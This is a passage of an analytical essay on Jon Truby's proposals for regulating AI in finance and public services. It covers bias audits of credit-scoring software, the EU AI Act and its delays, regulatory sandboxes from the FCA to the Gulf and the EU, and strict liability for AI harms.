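When an auditor finds a gap, Truby recommends that the bank use tools from a 2019 white paper by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the accounting firm PwC. One compares the results for advantaged and disadvantaged groups, and another adjusts the thresholds to minimize the difference. In the example, lowering the threshold for minority-language speakers to 560 might get another 40 of them approved, which would make both approval rates 60%.

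But now two applicants who both score 580 get different answers because of the language they speak, and language is one of the factors the Finnish tribunal objected to. Truby draws on both the ruling and the tool but does not address this conflict. If a statute required only "fairness", the bank would have to guess whether it meant equal treatment or equal results.

If the developer refused to change the software, Truby would let the country ban its sale or use, wherever the developer was based. He expects this to work as the EU's vehicle emissions standards do, because few manufacturers will give up a market of 500 million consumers. A small, poor country has much less leverage, and the developer might stay out of its market. For reasons like this, Truby prefers countries to act together. Emissions standards are also a slightly flawed model, because Volkswagen had passed emissions tests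 by cheating, as Truby knew from his own work.

He would also regulate programmers as a profession, like doctors or engineers. They would need a certificate that included training in bias and diversity, and companies that outsource their coding would have to check that their suppliers complied. None of the certificate courses he reviewed taught inclusivity or equality, or focused on the SDGs. In the example, a trained programmer might have asked at the start why the software needed to know an applicant's language. Truby offers no evidence on whether such courses change the code people write.

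### A benefit to the SDGs

Truby's most ambitious proposal is a "sustainable development test". Developers would have to design AI with a clear benefit to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and auditors would check that the benefit continued. He does not specify how to measure the benefit or how much would be enough to pass.

The loan software shows how much this leaves open. It might give 10,000 people their first bank loan, which helps with SDG 8, but some of them might fall into debt they cannot repay, and the bank might dismiss its loan officers. An auditor would need to know which targets count and whether progress on one can make up for damage to another. The auditor would also need a baseline, because the software may look excellent compared with no lending at all but poor compared with a careful human lender.

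Read literally, the test would also ban software with no obvious connection to development, such as a chess program. Perhaps Truby would accept that making people happier counts as well-being, but then almost anything would pass. A narrower rule, that AI must not seriously set back any SDG target, would be easier to apply because a regulator could look for specific harms. But it would drop the distinctive part of his proposal, the requirement that AI do some good as well as avoid harm.

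### What banks and their regulators should do

When *Banking on AI* appeared in May 2020, banks could generally experiment with AI under the licences they already held. Truby and colleagues found this unusual because financial regulators are normally cautious, and they suspected that the regulators were afraid of seeming hostile to innovation. They argued that the same rules should apply to firms that use AI to serve customers, firms that use it to comply with the law, and regulators who use it to monitor firms, though they did not draft new rules.

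Their reasons for including regulators are good. An unsupervised system that searches accounts for signs of laundering may force an honest business to explain transfers that a person would have recognised as ordinary. If a bank's software reports directly to the regulator and no one at the bank reads the reports, the staff may stop feeling responsible for obeying the law. But holding regulators to the same rules as banks could go too far. A regulator that explains exactly how it detects launderers will soon detect fewer of them, whereas a bank can tell a customer exactly why it refused a loan.

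The article also covers investment advice, where an adviser has to show that the advice suited the client. This is difficult if nobody can explain what the model did. Truby and colleagues suggest that regulators examine the settings a firm gave its model, because these show whether the firm was considering its clients or only its profits. They admit that a model may later change those settings itself, which makes it unclear who should pay for a mistake.

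Lenders were starting to judge people with no credit history by "alternative data", such as social media posts and online purchases. Truby and his colleagues want customers to know which data a lender used and where it came from, so that they can correct errors.

At the time, they considered Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) the strongest existing rule on AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects. Any one of three exceptions is enough to remove this right: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. At one point they write as if a lender had to meet all three, which makes the protection sound stronger than it is.

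### Software that predicts a person's choices

Truby and Brown (2020), in *Human digital thought clones*, discuss software that, with enough data, can imitate how a particular person thinks. Companies want it for micro-targeting, which means tailoring an advertisement or offer to one person. A lender could test a hundred offers on a customer's clone, then send the customer the highest interest rate the clone accepted.

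Truby and Brown argue that more jurisdictions urgently need laws like the GDPR, to protect people from harmful uses of their data and from clones made without their permission. Such laws would help by restricting the collection of data that a clone needs. But Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions with serious effects. A company that uses a clone to choose the best moment to show someone an advertisement may not have made such a decision, even if the person then buys something they would otherwise have refused. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation by AI, though a court would still have to decide when persuasion becomes harmful.

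### Credit scoring under the AI Act

The EU now classifies AI credit scoring as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives the example of a score that denies somebody a loan. According to Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, the category covers AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of "natural persons", except AI used to detect financial fraud. The category therefore covers the scoring of a shopkeeper who borrows in her own name, but not of a company.

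These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, almost eight years after Truby's article. The law firm Cooley dates the amending law's publication to 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) shows that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard for high-risk AI by October 2026. Developers who follow such a standard can presume that they meet the corresponding legal requirements. Even after the principles became law, somebody still had to work out what developers should measure.

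The Act includes much of what Truby wanted. It binds foreign developers who sell in the EU, as he proposed, and it provides for monitoring after a product goes on sale. But developers of credit-scoring software will generally assess their own compliance before they sell it, a much weaker check than an outside audit. The Act also has no system for certifying programmers and no SDG test. It classifies AI by risk and leaves most low-risk software unregulated, whether or not that software benefits society.

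Banks welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*), although since August they have had to tell customers when they are using a chatbot. The law is more uneven outside the EU. Research by the finance professor Habib Ahmed finds that AI regulation is still fragmented and that Britain and the United States have chosen a lighter approach (Durham University, 2026). Ahmed wants a separate framework for AI in finance, perhaps built on the EU's Act, which is close to what Truby, Brown and Dahdal asked for six years earlier.

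### Governments that use AI

Truby had another edited volume due from Palgrave in 2024, but it is unclear whether it came out. He has given his recent views on AI and public authority mainly in talks and an interview. In 2026, according to the NUS Centre for International Law, he gave a keynote on AI and the rule of law at a London meeting about parliaments and digital policy. In the interview, which was about his UNESCO Chair, he discussed how governments can use AI while preserving public accountability and access to remedies.

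If software wrongly stops someone's benefits, the agency may blame the supplier, and the supplier may blame the agency's data. At a roundtable in Hanoi on 8 June 2026, with officials and companies including Google and Meta, Truby raised the question of "accountability chains" that run from a system's design to the remedy, such as a new decision or compensation, and independent review. The NUS Centre for International Law's *Dr Jon Truby Participates as Catalyst Speaker* reports that he also asked what minimum duties of audit and disclosure there should be, but it does not record his answers.

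In 2020 he had already quoted one possible answer, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It recommended that courts be able to review every decision by a state authority, whether or not AI was involved, and that the people affected and their lawyers see all the data behind the decision. It also opposed letting AI decide court cases. For the person who lost their benefits, a right to see the data could matter more than an audit certificate, because it would let them show that the agency had the wrong income on file.

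In Hanoi, Truby also suggested that governments ask for sustainability disclosures when they buy AI for public purposes. This is a more practical way to pursue the SDGs than a test for all software. A ministry buying a system to assess farm loans can set in the contract how many new borrowers the system should reach and how much energy it may use, and can refuse to renew if the supplier falls short.

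## Why does he want new technology tested under a regulator's supervision?

Truby wants governments to regulate AI before it does serious harm, but a government that acts early knows little about the technology. It can learn more through a regulatory sandbox, in which firms test a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. This lets the regulator see what goes wrong while few people are using the product. Truby proposed reforms to Britain's sandbox for financial firms in 2018, and in 2021 he and three co-authors recommended sandboxes for high-risk AI.

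### From application to exit

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, opened its sandbox in June 2016. Until then, a start-up usually needed full authorisation, with the capital and systems that requires, before it could sell to its first customer. The FCA believed that some firms were abandoning good ideas at this stage without testing them.

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) sets out the procedure. A firm has to show that its product is for the financial services industry, is new, is likely to benefit consumers and needs a live test, and that the firm has studied the rules and the risks. If the FCA accepts the proposal, it assigns a case officer, who agrees with the firm on the size of the test, what to measure and how to protect customers. The firm then runs the test, updates the FCA on its progress and submits a final report. After the FCA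 reviews the report, the firm decides whether to launch.

One early participant promised to sell customers' houses within 90 days or lend them 95% of the market value, interest-free. The FCA made the firm hold extra capital so that it could still make the loans if too many houses went unsold. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), more people wanted the service than the firm had expected, and the firm used their comments to improve its prices. Every participant also needs an exit plan so that it can stop the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible.

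A firm without a licence can get a restricted one, which lets it do only as much business as the test requires. The FCA has used this tool most. For a firm that already has a licence, the FCA can explain how the rules apply, waive one of its own rules, or write a letter promising not to take enforcement action over the test. The letter protects the firm only from the FCA, so a customer who loses money can still claim against the firm.

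Several firms used the sandbox to test automated financial advice. In one test, the software sent customers its report at once, but the firm told them not to act on it until a qualified adviser had checked it and a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable. This let the firm test the whole process on real customers with little risk that bad advice would cost them money.

In the first year, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 of those began testing. Three quarters of the first group completed their tests, and about 90% of those went on towards a wider launch. Around a third of the firms in that group that tested changed their business model significantly. The FCA calls these early signs of success. But it had chosen about one applicant in three, partly for the quality of their ideas, so many might have done well without a sandbox. The scheme was also no help to firms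 that could not open a bank account, or to would-be insurers that could not raise the capital legally required even for a small test.

Deloitte's *FCA's regulatory sandbox process brings benefits and challenges to participating firms* (2018) surveyed participants and found broad support, though firms wanted more clarity about what happens at the end of a test. Buckley and colleagues (2020) are more sceptical. They argue that many of the benefits people attribute to sandboxes come from innovation hubs, through which a regulator advises new firms, and that a hub avoids most of a sandbox's drawbacks. This is a fair criticism of the British figures, because participants particularly valued access to the FCA's experts, which a hub could also provide. But a hub cannot show how customers behave when they use the product.

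### Sandbox 2.0

By August 2017, thirteen other jurisdictions had started sandboxes, including Singapore, Abu Dhabi and Bahrain. In *Fintech and the city*, Truby (2018) argued that this competition might force Britain to offer start-ups more after Brexit to keep London a leading financial centre. At the time, London hosted 17 of the world's top 50 fintech firms. The FCA now says more than 95 regulators have copied its sandbox.

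In 2015 the FCA considered exempting sandbox firms from authorisation, which would have required amending one of two British statutory orders. It rejected the idea because EU law required many kinds of financial firm to have a licence. Truby's article discusses amendments to the same two orders, which Parliament would be free to make after Brexit. But an exempt start-up would save time and money largely because its customers had fewer rights. The FCA had warned that they would lose the protection of the national compensation scheme and, in most cases, the financial ombudsman.

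Truby's boldest suggestion was to let sandbox firms raise money from "amateur private investors worldwide". He had some reason to seek new sources of finance, since 34% of firms in a British fintech census called raising equity a key problem. He also wanted strong protections for these investors. But a sandbox protects customers mainly by keeping the test small, which does little for investors, who can lose their savings if the company fails a year after a successful test. Britain cannot waive another country's rules, so a firm that sold shares to Americans would also have to comply with American securities law.

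### A shared sandbox for the Gulf

A start-up that tests a payment app in Bahrain satisfies only the Bahraini central bank. To sell the app in Saudi Arabia, it has to satisfy another regulator. A regional sandbox could let it run one test for several countries.

*Sandboxes in the desert* (2022), which Truby wrote with colleagues from Doha, considers such a scheme for Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Oman, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. These countries have similar cultures and economies, and all six had introduced national sandboxes or were doing so, partly to diversify their economies. The article concludes that governments would first have to overcome serious obstacles, above all regional politics and the sensitivity of financial data. Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and the Emirates had cut ties with Qatar from 2017 to 2021, and a joint test might require governments to share data on their citizens'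 payments with a recent adversary.

The article also suggests that a well-designed regional sandbox could help mend those ties. Perhaps it could, but the governments would need a good deal of trust to start one. They might begin with something like the "virtual sandbox" the FCA suggested in 2015, in which firms test products on public data without real customers.

It is also unclear how much firms need a regional scheme. MEED's *Sandboxes spur innovation in the Middle East* reports that Bahrain's own sandbox has helped more than 100 companies. One of them, the cryptocurrency firm Rain Financial, left it in 2019 and now operates across the Gulf.

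### Why strict liability might deter too much

Suppose a hospital's software misses a tumour. In an ordinary negligence case, the patient must show that somebody failed to take reasonable care, which may be impossible if even the developer cannot explain the software's result. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care.

Strict liability also gives developers a reason to prevent harm, much as Truby's emissions taxes give shipowners a reason to burn less fuel. A developer who has to pay for every injury will make the product safer wherever that costs less than the injuries, and will drop it if the injuries cost more than it earns. But while a shipowner knows roughly how much carbon dioxide a tonne of fuel releases, the developer of a new AI system may have little idea how often it will hurt someone.

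In *A Sandbox Approach to Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2021), Truby, Brown, Ibrahim and Caudevilla Parellada accept strict liability but argue that on its own it would discourage innovation, especially by small and medium-sized firms. According to The Regulatory Review's *Creating a Safe Testing Space for High-Risk AI* (2023), they think it would amount to a ban on developing some "black box" systems, whose workings are hard to inspect or test. They therefore want to combine strict liability with a sandbox, where developers could explore what a system can do, try it in a particular setting or check that it complies with the rules. The question of liability would arise only after successful testing.

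That could mean that a firm faces most of its liability after the test, because it has few users before then. It could also mean that the firm owes nothing for harm during the test, in which case a patient injured in a trial would bear the loss so that the developer could learn from it. One of the safeguards the FCA considered would avoid this by requiring a firm to compensate customers for any losses in the test and to prove beforehand that it had the money to do so.

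### The argument in figures

The figures in this example are invented. A firm expects to make $2 million from a diagnostic tool, before paying for any harm, and there is a 5% chance that the tool will cause $50 million of harm. Under strict liability, the firm's expected liability is:

5% × $50 million = $2.5 million

That is more than the profit, so the firm does not launch. If testing in a sandbox leads to changes that cut the chance of harm to 1%, the sum becomes:

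1% × $50 million = $0.5 million

The firm can now expect to keep $1.5 million, less the cost of the test, so it launches.

This is the result Truby and his co-authors want, but it doesn't show that stopping the untested tool through strict liability was a mistake. The firm stood to gain $2 million by exposing other people to an expected loss of $2.5 million. Unless somebody else gained from the tool, society was better off without it. If patients would also have gained $1 million in better health beyond what they paid, total benefits would have been $3 million, and strict liability would have deterred a worthwhile launch.

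Even without a sandbox, strict liability gives the firm a reason to test, because reducing the risk saves it $2 million in expected liability. The sandbox helps only if the firm could not have run an equally good test alone, perhaps because the law barred it from using the tool on patients or because it did not know what the regulator would accept.

Strict liability may even deter small firms too little. If the firm in the example has only $10 million, it cannot pay more than that, so its expected liability before testing is only $0.5 million. It will launch the untested tool, and if the worst happens, its victims will not receive most of what they are owed. Compulsory insurance would correct this, because an insurer would charge for the whole risk, but the small firm would then face the full deterrent that worries Truby and his co-authors.

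Finally, a small test may miss a rare danger. If a tool seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial with 500 patients has only about a 5% chance of including such a case. A sandbox is much better at finding common faults, such as a tool that performs badly on older patients. The firm would therefore need to keep monitoring the tool after it left the sandbox.

### What became of strict liability in the EU

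In October 2020, the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and a cap of €2 million on compensation for death or injury. A cap that low would greatly weaken the case for using a sandbox to relieve firms of liability, because a firm with a 5% risk of one accident would pay at most €100,000 on average.

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 did not go as far. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and withdrew it in October.

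Victims must now rely on national law and on a revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into effect by 9 December 2026. The directive covers software and does not require proof of carelessness. The victim must show that the product was defective, but a court can presume this if the technology makes it too hard to prove. The directive therefore imposes a limited form of strict liability on developers and only partly solves the problem that Truby and his co-authors described.

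### The AI Act's sandboxes

The EU adopted sandboxes, but there is no evidence that the 2021 article influenced that decision. The Commission had already included them in its April 2021 draft of the AI Act, and the article presents them as an idea that European regulators had embraced.

Under the Act, a developer and a national authority agree on a plan before testing. CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes* explains that the plan must cover objectives, timing, methods and safeguards. Under the draft rules, a system would qualify only if it was not yet on the market or its developer was changing it significantly. After testing, the authority issues written proof of participation and an exit report.

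A developer that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined under the Act for breaking its rules, but it remains liable to third parties for any harm it causes during testing. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports the criticism that this liability may deter developers from taking part. That criticism applies to the EU's version rather than to Truby's proposal, at least if his would suspend liability during the test. But the deterrent need not be large. If the firm in the example tested its tool on one hundredth of its expected patients, and the possible harm shrank in proportion to $500,000, its expected liability would be only $25,000. The EU's rule seems better, because the firm can plan for such a cost more easily than an injured patient can.

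Developers also have reason to stay out of the EU's sandboxes because the authorities can advise them on the law but generally cannot relax it. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI regulatory sandboxes* that the purpose is to make sure systems comply before they reach the market. This is much narrower than the "safe space" that Truby and his co-authors had in mind. The limit comes from EU law and does not apply to all sandboxes. Utah's AI sandbox, for example, can offer participants some relief from regulation, according to IAPP's *How different jurisdictions approach AI regulatory sandboxes*.

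The exit report also has limited legal value. Under *Article 57* of the Act, the authorities must take it "positively into account" and speed up their assessment to a reasonable extent. But the report does not create a presumption that the system complies, whereas following an official technical standard does. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation* confirms that, under the draft rules, the report would not have the legal effect of a declaration of conformity. A developer may therefore go through months of testing and still have to complete the normal procedure. This too is mainly a problem with the EU's version. Under strict liability, a certificate would not excuse a developer from paying for harm, so the value of Truby's sandbox would have to come from making products safer.

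A regulator cannot supervise a test properly without learning how the system works, but a developer may worry that its secrets will reach a competitor. The Act partly addresses this confidentiality problem by requiring the developer's agreement before the Commission can see an exit report, and the consent of both the developer and the national authority before the report is published.

The most awkward objection for Truby is the cost to small firms, because they are the firms he most wants to help. They can use the EU's sandboxes for free, but, as The Regulatory Review points out, they may lack the lawyers and compliance staff to apply and to deal with a regulator for months. A large company could spread that cost over many products. To work for small firms, his sandbox would need a simple application and a lot of help from the regulator, which would make it expensive to run.

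The EU also faces a version of the problem that Truby and his colleagues found in the Gulf, because many states have to run one system. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that some authorities may have more resources than others and that developers may choose the least demanding sandbox. The Commission published draft common rules in December 2025 but had not adopted them by April 2026. Amendments to the Act in 2026 gave each member state an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to have at least one sandbox running. They also allow the Commission's AI Office to set up an EU-wide sandbox, according to the European Parliament. Developers could not seek out a lenient authority within the EU-wide sandbox, but they could still choose a national sandbox.

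Spain started early, and its experience helped its AI supervisory agency publish guidelines in December 2025 on complying with the Act (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Singapore used a sandbox in 2023 to look for gaps in the methods for evaluating large language models. Regulators learned something from both exercises that firms outside the sandbox can also use. Neither exercise has yet produced evidence that sandbox testing makes high-risk AI less likely to injure people.
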